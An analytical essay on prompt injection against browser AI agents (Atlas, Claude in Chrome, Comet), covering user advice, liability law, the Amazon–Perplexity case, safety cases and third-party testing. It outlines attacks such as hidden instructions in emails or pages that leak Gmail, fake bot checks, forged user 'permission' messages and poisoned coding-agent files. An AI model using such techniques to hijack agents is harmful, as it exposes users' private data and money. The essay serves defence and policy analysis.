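Where code can't enforce a limit, the firms ask other people to be careful. They give Maya advice on how to use her agent, and they give her employer's administrators settings to configure. The agents also visit websites whose owners may never have agreed to it. If something goes wrong, contracts and the law determine who pays, and that may not be the firm that built the agent.

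### What does Maya have to do?

In December 2025, OpenAI asked Atlas users to limit the agent's access to their accounts, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. It warned against prompts like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because a vague task makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. Maya's request for a summary is narrower, but the agent still has to be logged in to her mailbox.

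Anthropic asks more of users. It advises them to start with sites they trust, avoid content from unknown people, and consider a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Users should stop Claude immediately if it opens an unexpected website or asks for sensitive information. They should also check what is on the screen before opening Claude's side panel, because Claude takes a screenshot of the active tab.

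Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome for medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data, or sites that contain other people's personal information. A mailbox contains such information, and strangers can write to it, so the advice, taken literally, rules out the summary that Maya wants. Yet Anthropic promotes the product for internal dashboards and vendor portals, which Claude opens with the user's own logins. Customers who followed the advice would have to give up much of what the announcement offers, so Anthropic can hardly count on them to follow it.

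OpenAI also tried to keep users watching the agent. Atlas had a Watch Mode that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user left the tab. Willison tried a banking site and GitHub the day after launch, and Atlas kept working on both when he switched to another application. OpenAI may have fixed this later. But watching doesn't help much if the user can't see the attack. In Zenity's test of Claude in Chrome, the user saw an ordinary summary while her inbox leaked.

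### Is this an unfair burden?

Willison objected that OpenAI was leaving security decisions to its users, which he called "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". OpenAI's security chief had compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and wanted everyone to learn responsible use. Willison doubted that the average person ever learned to avoid viruses, and gave more credit to phones, which tightly restrict what software can do.

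The best reply is that only the user knows what she wanted. If the agent proposes sending the payslip to an accountant, a classifier can't determine whether Maya agreed to that on the phone yesterday. The agent therefore has to ask her about some actions.

This reply justifies asking Maya only the questions she can answer. She knows whether she wants to send this file to this address, but she probably doesn't know whether a piece of JavaScript is harmless. The harness should take the file name and address directly from the pending action, since a hijacked model might describe the action misleadingly. Zenity's Google Drive attack succeeded after the user approved a reasonable-looking plan, so a confirmation can fail even when Maya reads it.

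Frequent approval requests also wear people out. If Claude asked before every click, summarizing forty emails would take at least forty approvals, and Maya would probably have stopped reading the requests before she reached the delivery notice.

### Anthropic takes back most of the approvals

In August 2026, Anthropic took over much of this work by making "Automatically approve" the default in the side panel of Claude Cowork. Claude now pauses only when its action classifier flags a risk or when an action still requires confirmation, such as downloading a file. Users can switch back to approving everything themselves.

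This answers much of Willison's objection. Anthropic sees far more attacks than any user does, and its classifier isn't affected by boredom. Anthropic has also reduced the need to trust Claude with passwords. With 1Password for Claude, the password manager fills in the login, so the password never enters the model's input, though Claude can still access the mailbox afterwards.

When the classifier misses an attack, though, Maya is now less likely to be asked. The wording of her request also matters more, because the classifier checks the agent's actions against it. "Deal with my email" would match almost anything an attacker wanted to send. Maya also gives up some privacy, since the classifier can see the latest screenshot and Anthropic may keep a copy.

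Anthropic has taken over the checking from users, who no longer approve each step. It still tells them that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" Claude performs on their behalf, including messages, purchases and access to data.

### What do administrators decide?

In a company, an administrator makes some of the decisions instead of Maya. The administrator can limit Claude to approved sites, block particular sites, or turn the extension off for everyone. Anthropic recommends a restrictive list of approved tools for organisations with sensitive data.

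This is a more reasonable request than the advice to individuals. An administrator decides once for the whole company, can get help from security staff, and sets a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But someone must still decide whether the mail site belongs on the list, and most employees will want it there.

An administrator at a health organisation can take on considerable risk by enabling Claude in Chrome. The product is off by default for customers that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, but an account owner can turn it on and choose the permitted sites. Anthropic does not include the product in its business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires before a supplier may handle patient records. If a hospital lets Claude open those records anyway, it can't rely on that agreement if they leak.

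### Who bears a mistaken purchase?

Suppose an attacker gets Maya's agent to buy an expensive coffee maker. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for their inputs "and all Actions". Users also promise that directing Claude to act will not break any applicable law. Maya could argue that she never directed this purchase and that Claude didn't make it on her behalf. A court would have to decide whether the clause covers an action that an attacker caused.

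Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI firms' terms, classifies Anthropic's October 2025 terms as allocating risk implicitly. Anthropic offered the service "as is", without a warranty, and limited its liability. But it did not expressly deny that Claude acts as the user's agent or owes her a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put her interests first. Maya could therefore argue that Claude was her agent or owed her that duty, though the argument would not be easy to make.

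Anthropic's liability would also be small. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's May 2026 consumer terms capped it at the fees paid or $100. Anthropic had issued newer terms by October. ConductAtlas also reports that OpenAI caps its liability at the amount paid over the previous 12 months or $100. A customer paying $20 a month would have paid $240 in a year, which might cover the coffee maker but not a stolen salary payment.

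ConductAtlas found a warning, in another set of Anthropic's terms, that actions may not "operate as you intended" and that users should not rely on them without independent confirmation. That makes sense for a summary, which Maya can compare with the emails, but less sense for a forwarded payslip, because the attacker has the file before she can check the action.

OpenAI also passes some duties to people who build on ChatGPT. Under its *Service Terms*, someone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT is responsible for making sure that any "Action", meaning an outside service connected to it, follows OpenAI's developer terms. Another firm can use "action" to mean something very different, so a customer comparing the firms' promises has to check the definitions.

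Courts don't always enforce such clauses, even if Maya has accepted them. EU law lets courts disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts, and many American states won't let a company exclude liability for gross negligence.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, assigns duties according to what a company or person does with an AI system. Article 3(3) defines a provider as one who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as one who uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is part of a personal, non-professional activity.

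Anthropic is the provider of both Claude and Claude in Chrome, and Perplexity is the provider of Comet even when it runs on a rival's model. Maya is neither provider nor deployer when she uses an agent for her private email, but when she uses it at work, her employer is the deployer.

The Act also covers firms that build products on their own models. Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" as one that builds a model into an AI system, whether the model is its own or another firm's. According to Recital 97, when a firm puts its own model into its own product, the duties for models continue to apply alongside the duties for systems.

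But these duties don't require the firm to show that Maya's mailbox is safe. Article 53 requires model providers to keep technical documentation and to explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that build on it. When the same firm makes the model and builds the product, the explanation stays inside the firm. The EU's AI Office can request the technical documentation, but no independent company needs the explanation to build the product.

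Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The testing concerns "systemic" risks, meaning those with a significant effect across the EU market. An attack that hijacked thousands of mailboxes might qualify, but the theft of one payslip wouldn't. The duties for models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

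For complete systems, Article 15 addresses the problem much more directly. It requires only high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. An agent for general browsing normally isn't high-risk, but one intended for sorting job applications would be, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

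An employer could change that classification by giving a general browser agent the purpose of screening applicants. Article 25 could then make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. An ordinary deployer of a high-risk system has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system.

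The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them, and in March 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a delay to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The delay makes little difference to Maya, since Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to an agent that summarises her email.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), may eventually require more of browser makers. It covers software sold in the EU and lists browsers among its "important" products. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, including the duty to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Firms would then have a stronger reason to argue, as some did after Zenity's reports, that an agent's openness to persuasion isn't a vulnerability. Regulators may disagree, particularly where a tool ran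 without the usual approval.

### The new Product Liability Directive

If an agent harms Maya, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is more useful to her than the AI Act. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to agents already on sale by then, although a large enough update after that date may count as a new product.

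Maya would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the firm was careless. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the firm presented the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety.

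The firms' published warnings would count, but the Directive's recitals state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. OpenAI and Anthropic could respond that nobody is entitled to expect complete resistance to prompt injection, because no firm knows how to provide it. Maya would have a stronger argument if she pointed to a specific missing limit. If code could have stopped the agent from sending mail while it wrote a summary, the firm could have prevented the harm without solving prompt injection.

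The firm also couldn't just blame the attacker. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. But the firm can ask a court to reduce the compensation if Maya was also at fault, for instance because she approved an obviously suspicious request. It could then use its advice to users as evidence against those who ignored it.

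A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. Article 11 removes that defence where the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, if the manufacturer controls the software. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.5 looked strong in November 2025 but weak against better attacks nine months later. A firm that left such safeguards unchanged could not defend itself by citing the earlier result.

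The Directive also makes it easier to get evidence. If Maya presents a plausible claim, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant records under Article 9. If the firm refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Article 10 also allows a presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The firm can rebut this presumption, but it would have to produce something like the demonstration that it never had to publish.

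An integrated firm is a convenient defendant because it holds the records for both the model and the harness. But if one firm made a defective model and another built it into a defective product, Articles 8 and 12 would still generally let Maya claim full compensation from either firm.

The Directive's main weakness in her case is that it doesn't cover purely financial losses or the loss of privacy. Article 6 covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but only if the data was not for professional use.

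| What the hijacked agent does | Product Liability Directive | Other possible remedy in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently deletes Maya's private emails | Covers the loss | Claim under her contract with the firm |
| Deletes files she uses only for work | Doesn't cover it | Her employer's contract with the firm |
| Buys a coffee maker she doesn't want | Doesn't cover it | 14-day right to return most online purchases |
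| Forwards her payslip to a stranger | Doesn't cover the loss of privacy | Claim under data protection law |

The new rules therefore don't cover the forwarded payslip, although it is the most typical harm from prompt injection. Maya might instead use Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to compensation when a company harms them by breaching that law. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove poor security, but that the organisation in charge of the data must prove its security was appropriate. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

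That would put the burden of proof on the firm, as Maya wants. But she would have difficulty showing that the firm, not she, was legally in charge of what the agent did with her mailbox. The firm decides how the agent works, but she chose the task and supplied the login.

### What could she claim in the United States?

American law has no single equivalent of the Directive. Maya would have to combine claims under contract, state tort and consumer protection law, and the firm's first defense would be its liability cap.

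Maya could claim negligence if the firm's failure to take reasonable care harmed her. A defendant sometimes escapes liability when a criminal's unexpected act caused the harm, but prompt injection is hardly unexpected when the firms have warned about it since launch. The firms can also use those warnings to argue that she knew and accepted the risk. In many states, the economic loss rule prevents people from using negligence or product liability to recover purely financial losses.

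Courts also disagree on whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot service, to proceed after a teenager's death. That decision may help people who are physically injured, but it does much less for someone who has lost a payslip.

For an unwanted purchase, Maya may do better to start with her credit card company. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a use is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A shop could argue that Maya gave her agent authority to buy things and that the agent used it badly.

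Under the federal E-SIGN Act, software can make contracts, provided its action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. The Act doesn't address what happens when a stranger has taken control of the software. A court would probably attribute the order to Maya if it looked at the login, but it might not if it looked at who chose the purchase.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, allows some victims to sue. Maya could in principle use it to sue the attacker if she could find him. But the Act expressly excludes claims for negligent software design, so she couldn't use it to sue OpenAI or Anthropic for building a weak agent.

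Consumer protection law might help if a firm made misleading claims about safety. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and many states' laws let consumers sue. The firms' warnings would make such a case harder. A reassuring figure with little evidence behind it, such as Anthropic's "less than 0.08%", would be easier to challenge than a statement that the risk is not zero.

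### Can a website refuse the agent?

All of this assumes that the agent is allowed to use the website. Amazon disputes that, and its lawsuit against Perplexity over Comet is the leading American case on the question.

The dispute began before Comet. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained about an earlier service in which Perplexity bought products through Amazon accounts it managed, making returns difficult for customers. Amazon wrote that Perplexity had agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the Amazon store until the two companies reached terms. Amazon then found Comet shopping there in August 2025.

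Amazon then put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, according to Amazon's complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that Perplexity declined to identify its assistant in the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request.

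Amazon sued Perplexity in November. Perplexity argued that customers may choose their own shopping assistant and that their credentials stay on their own computers, and it accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Amazon has its own shopping agents, and it sells advertising, which an agent mostly skips when it goes straight to a product. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue for the previous year at $68 billion.

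In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

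On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out:

1. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers return an instruction, such as where to click.
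4. The assistant carries it out in the user's browser, which then contacts Amazon.

Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court decided that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon under the CFAA. The court also ruled out the assistant, because the law requires a person and the court considered the assistant a tool. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of AI agents into criminals.

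The court avoided ruling that users are responsible for whatever their agents do. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable "in other contexts, including tort claims". A court could agree that Maya accessed her mailbox and still hold the firm responsible for giving her an agent that forwarded the payslip.

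The result could be different for agents that run on the firm's own machines. Meta's agent, Muse, runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot, and OpenAI can run ChatGPT Work on its own servers. In those setups, the firm's machine contacts the website directly, which Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise companies to avoid. That advice conflicts with security, because a hosted computer keeps a hijacked agent away from the user's own files.

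The ruling also leaves users exposed to action by Amazon. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear with McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Suing its own customers would be bad for Amazon's business, but Amazon could close their accounts. Anthropic already puts this risk on its customers by making them responsible for respecting any restrictions that websites put on automated access.

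On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again refused Amazon's request to ban Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the servers did more than the court believed, the court's account of who accessed Amazon might be wrong.

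Amazon blocked Muse in September, without waiting for a judgment, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Anyone who sends Muse to the store now sees a notice that an unauthorised agent has violated Amazon's conditions.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves has some merit as a safety measure, whatever Amazon's commercial motives. A shop that knows an agent is placing an order could send a code to the customer's phone and wait for her to enter it. A hijacked agent couldn't pass that check unless it could also read her messages. The check would have been useful when Rufus completed an order for a hijacked Atlas. But Amazon could also use the identification to block the agent, so Perplexity has little reason to provide it without an agreement on how Amazon may use it.

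## What would a safety case from a single owner need, and who could check it?

A safety case has to establish whether an agent is safe enough before it opens Maya's mailbox, whereas the law mostly determines who pays after the agent has forwarded her payslip. None of the firms appears to have published a full safety case for a browser agent, but researchers have developed the method in enough detail to sketch what one would contain.

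*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope states which system the case covers and how people will use it. The objectives define how safe the system has to be, and the arguments and evidence have to show that it meets them. The developer normally writes the case, somebody independent reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise, so a firm can't make its case just by pointing out that nobody has reported stolen data.

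Safety cases have critics even in industries that have used them for decades. Buhl and colleagues cite engineers who think safety cases create false assurance. Their review also found little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the adoption of safety cases for general-purpose AI as limited and their suitability as contested.

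*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the closest worked example, though it covers misuse by customers rather than prompt injection. In it, a hypothetical developer must show that criminals can't get much help from its AI assistant. The top claim sets a limit on the expected harm, and supporting claims cover the tests, the safeguards and the speed of repair. The developer can ban the attacker's account because the attacker is a customer. In prompt injection the customer is the victim, and the attacker may need only the customer's email address, so there may be no account to ban.

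### A safety case for Maya's mailbox

Suppose an integrated firm chose this top claim:

*When people use this version of the agent, with its default settings, to summarise and answer email, injected content seriously harms no more than one user in 100,000 a year.*

Serious harm could mean that a private document reaches a stranger, or that the user loses money, an account or files she can't recover. The limit of one in 100,000 is invented, but a firm would have to choose some number. With a million users, that limit allows ten victims a year.

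Let N be the number of hostile emails that the average user's agent reads in a year. Let p be the share of them that hijack the agent despite the model's training and the safeguards, and q the share of hijackings that cause serious harm despite the limits on what the agent can do. The expected number of serious harms per user is then

R = N × p × q

If N is 1 and p is 0.3%, the rate Anthropic reported for Fable 5 with full safeguards, q can be at most 1/300, so the limits on the agent's actions would have to make 299 of every 300 hijackings harmless. Without those limits, q could be as high as 1, and the firm would have to show that p is below 0.001%. Showing that would take about 300,000 independent test attacks, even if all of them failed. Anthropic's published browser result for Opus 5 rests on 1,290 attempts in 129 environments.

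So the enforced limits have to do most of the work, and the other claims can't be dropped either, because some harmful actions, like replying to an email, are also what Maya wants. The whole case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely follows instructions in emails | Tests of this model by attackers who adapt, with a result for each kind of attack | The firm and its hired testers | Anthropic's success rates, without the attacks; no rate from OpenAI for its browser agent |
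| The safeguards catch most attacks that fool the model | Tests with each safeguard on and off, and a search for attacks that beat all of them | The firm | Anthropic's rates with and without its safeguards |
| Code prevents the most harmful actions | The list of blocked actions, the code, and attempts to get around it | The firm, and Google for an extension in Chrome | Descriptions of some limits, and outsiders' reports of bypasses |
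| The firm stops a working attack after very few victims | Logs, confirmed hijackings, and the time from the first victim to the block | The firm | Repair times for some reported flaws, but no count of victims |
| Users refuse harmful requests for approval | Trials in which users face misleading requests | The firm, if it has run any | Advice to users |

The claim about safeguards is harder to support than it looks, because the safeguards may fail together. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest testing AI guardrails for common mode failures, in which several protections fail in the same way at the same time. In a hypothetical system, 4% of attacks get past the model, and a page detector and an action classifier each miss 10%. If the three fail independently, only 0.04% of attacks succeed, but if every attack that fools the model also fools the other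 two, 4% succeed, a hundred times as many.

An integrated firm may be particularly exposed to this. Anthropic uses the same library of attacks to train its models and to improve the safeguards around them. That helps against the attacks in the library, but an attack of a kind nobody at Anthropic has thought of could get past every layer. Tests of the complete product account for the overlap between safeguards, but only for the attacks tested.

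The firm has to repair its agent very quickly. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer can forecast risk a month ahead and correct its product within that month, a period they call arbitrary. A browser agent's maker would have much less time. An email that works on every copy of the agent would use up the year's allowance once ten users' agents had opened it. Even a patch the next day would be far too late, so the firm would need evidence that its monitoring can detect a hijacking almost immediately.

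Test results are also only part of what engineers normally expect from a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases concentrate on tests at the time of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. They warn of "paper safety", where a document only approves a decision already made. Attack success rates would not be enough in a safety case for Claude in Chrome. Anthropic would also have to explain why it let Claude run JavaScript in a logged-in session without the usual approval, which is the decision Zenity exploited.

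### The same case with two firms

If one firm trains the model and another builds the agent, neither can write the whole case. Engineers handle this with a safety contract, which states what a component will do, under which conditions, and how confident its maker is. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) gives the example of a factory pressure sensor, where the sensor's maker supplies the contract and the evidence, and the firm that assembles the factory's systems decides whether a sensor of that kind is good enough. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) adds that a component's guarantee holds only if its environment, including the other components, meets the stated conditions.

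A model provider might guarantee that its model resists 99% of a given set of attacks if the deployer marks page text as untrusted and uses a particular version. Deployers don't currently get such a specific guarantee. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through an imaginary robotics company's decision about using an AI coding agent. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model alone, and that developers of the leading models don't supply one.

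It would also be difficult to write. McDermid and colleagues recall an electric motor for cars that a buyer could fit to each wheel or to an axle. The safety engineers had to analyse every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A model provider has the same problem on a much larger scale, since its model may end up in Comet, in Copilot or in a harness that a user has downloaded.

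These are the main assumptions that would have to pass between the two firms, and what becomes of them under one owner:

| Assumption | Separate firms | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| The product runs the model that the testers attacked | The provider must promise not to change it without notice | The firm can check this itself |
| The harness presents pages as the model's training expects | The deployer must follow the provider's instructions | The firm can train and test the two together |
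| News of an attack reaches the people who retrain the model | The firms need an agreement to share data | No agreement needed, but privacy limits remain |
| The browser keeps other extensions out of the agent's trusted channels | The browser's maker must ensure it | The firm can ensure it only if it also owns the browser |
| Blocking an action on a website leaves no other way to do it | Depends on the website | Still depends on the website |
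| The tests resemble future attacks | Neither firm can promise it | The firm can't promise it either |
| Users notice a harmful request for approval | Neither firm can promise it | The firm can't promise it either |

Integration deals well with the assumptions in the top three rows. The one about the model's version matters a good deal in practice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a provider may update a model without notice, so the system a deployer tested may no longer be the one its customers are using. An integrated firm can hold back the update until it has repeated the tests. Integration doesn't change the bottom three rows, which include the assumption that most weakens any claim about the model.

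Two firms that sign a safety contract have to write down their assumptions, and a reviewer can read them. Inside a single firm, the people who train the model and the people who build the extension can rely on each other for years without recording what they rely on. Anthropic's list of trusted addresses let in a CAPTCHA supplier's old software, probably because nobody had ever had to list who could send the extension a message.

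### What if the firm grades its own test?

An integrated firm can write the safety claim, choose the test, run it, grade the answers and earn money from the release. Anthropic has done all of this for Claude in Chrome, and it itself judged the few successful attacks on Fable 5 to be of low severity.

The company has good explanations for its choices. For example, it changed how it graded the results because the old grading model was no longer available. But outsiders have to take every explanation on trust, and the August announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind its percentages. The company would also have been the one to decide whether the rate was acceptable if it had been 3% instead of 0.3%.

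A firm's conflict of interest probably affects which tests it runs and which results it releases more than whether the published numbers are true. Anthropic has published unflattering results, such as Mythos 5 doing far worse than its predecessor without safeguards. OpenAI published no success rate for Atlas, and nothing required it to.

Other industries also let developers do most of the safety analysis, because developers know the design best. The difference, according to McDermid and colleagues, is that someone independent then examines the analysis, and the required independence generally rises with the possible harm. A stolen payslip does less harm than a plane crash, so a browser agent may not need a reviewer as independent as an aviation regulator. But a firm whose agent reads a million mailboxes should need more than its own product team's approval.

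A polished safety case could also hide how little anyone has thought about the risk. Barrett and colleagues worry that developers now use AI to write safety cases, so a coherent argument no longer proves that a person understands it. They propose that whoever approves a release should have to explain the case, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they don't understand. For example, an executive at OpenAI might have to explain, without notes, what would still protect a mailbox if the page detector failed. Barrett's team has written such questions but hasn't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

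### What have outsiders been able to check?

Public documents give outsiders very little to check. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, and no information on third-party testing for 23. They could document such testing for only three products, Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, none of them Google's. For the five browser agents, 24 of the 40 entries on safety were empty. For Comet, they found no safety evaluation of the agent and no third-party testing.

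"None found" in the index means only that the researchers found nothing public by the end of 2025. Trail of Bits had tested Comet by attacking it in April 2025, three months before the browser's release, but published its account in February 2026, after the index had closed.

The testers divided Comet into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and looked for ways the assistant's tools could carry data between them. They then built five attacks. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, each attack sent her Gmail messages to a server the testers controlled. One page was disguised as a check for bots. Another contained a fake message from the user giving the agent "permission" to share her data. One attack worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelt three words in a threatening message; when they corrected the spelling, the agent detected the fraud.

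A tester who spelled everything correctly would have recorded that attack as a failure, and any test of this kind could miss an attack in the same way. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company to "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave reported its Reddit attack sixteen days after the launch. The audit was useful and came early enough to change the product, but the published account includes no success rates and no retest, so Maya can't tell from it how safe Comet was when she could first install it.

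In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI agent that browses the web from a hosted computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new software flaws, which at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on sites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

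Neither a test of the model alone nor an ordinary search for software bugs would have caught this attack. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current evaluations generally overlook such interactions between components. The episode is also good evidence for integration, since OpenAI could repair any part without asking a supplier. But the account is OpenAI's own, and the product was neither Atlas nor one of its successors.

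Anyone can repeat the tests in Saban (2026), *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, a browser benchmark published in June with its code, attacks and records. It has 793 test runs on eight imitation websites, including a bank and a mailbox. Most runs gave older models simple tasks. The more important 140 gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 longer tasks, and no attack succeeded in them. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its standing instructions were to follow any notices on the page, which suggests that its resistance comes from training.

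From 140 runs without a successful attack, Saban calculates that the true success rate could be as high as 2.6%. (The simpler formula 3/n gives 2.1% because it uses a less strict standard.) That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, which Saban wrote by hand from descriptions in earlier papers. An automated attacker also failed, but it had only five tries with each basic attack on each task, and the whole attempt cost about $10.

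The same models did very badly outside the browser. When Saban's team hid instructions in files that coding agents load before they start work, the best attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 40 of 40 runs and against GPT-5.4 in 79 of 100. Even within the browser, the result doesn't carry over from one test to another. Wang and colleagues used different attacks and a different harness, and in their tests Comet leaked private data in most of its runs with Sonnet 4.6. A buyer who had seen only Saban's browser result of zero would have been badly misled about Comet.

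Saban also checked whether anyone could still reproduce the results of six earlier papers on attacking such agents. In four of them, the model was no longer available and the researchers had not released the exact attack texts, so nobody can now check the results. Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded in 49% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 but only 1.3% against Sonnet 4.6. Both models were still available, but outsiders could not repeat the test because only Anthropic had the attacks.

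### Do separate firms check each other?

A company that deploys another firm's model has a reason to distrust that firm's figures, because its own customers suffer if the figures are wrong. It can test several models and switch to the best. Perplexity has done much of this, comparing seven models from other firms in experiments and releasing a detector to the public. Anthropic makes both its browser extension and the underlying model, so the extension has no separate deployer to make these checks.

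In practice the check is weak. The deployer can test the model, but the provider usually has no reason to test the deployer's harness, where many of the worst flaws have been. Switching providers offers limited protection because nearly all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation for the browser from Perplexity, the deployer that perhaps knows its suppliers' weaknesses best.

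The opposite view is that a chain of firms mainly hides risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the firm or person at the end of the chain may not know about a danger. A supplier may keep it confidential, may not have noticed it, or may have built a part that is dangerous only in combination with somebody else's. An integrated firm avoids the confidentiality problem internally and has a better chance of finding the other two kinds of danger if it looks for them.

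It seems fair to say that separation gives a deployer the means to check its supplier without making sure that it does.

Integration doesn't remove this check completely, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell their models to others. Perplexity's researchers, for example, attacked Sonnet 5, which Anthropic uses in its own products. Large customers can provide a similar check. A bank that wants Claude in Chrome for 10,000 employees can hire its own testers and refuse to buy. Maya can't hire testers, and neither she nor the bank can see the extension's internal tests.

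### What would let outsiders check?

The easiest improvement would be for Anthropic to publish the attacks from its retired browser test. None of them works on its current models, so releasing them would do little harm to its own users, and anyone could then run them on Comet or ChatGPT's browser. Some might still work there, so Anthropic would first have to warn the other firms and give them time to fix any weaknesses. A public test also loses its value once firms train on it, so outsiders would need a second set of attacks that an independent tester keeps secret, renews regularly and runs on every firm's finished product.

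Firms could publish their sample sizes now. If an attack success rate of 0.3% comes from three successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.06% to 0.9%. If it comes from 300 in 100,000, the range narrows to about 0.27% to 0.34%. Readers also need the number of separate environments, the versions of the model and safeguards, and any excluded results. Saban, for instance, excluded a banking task because the correct balance had changed during the experiment, and disclosed that two attacks on it had counted as successes.

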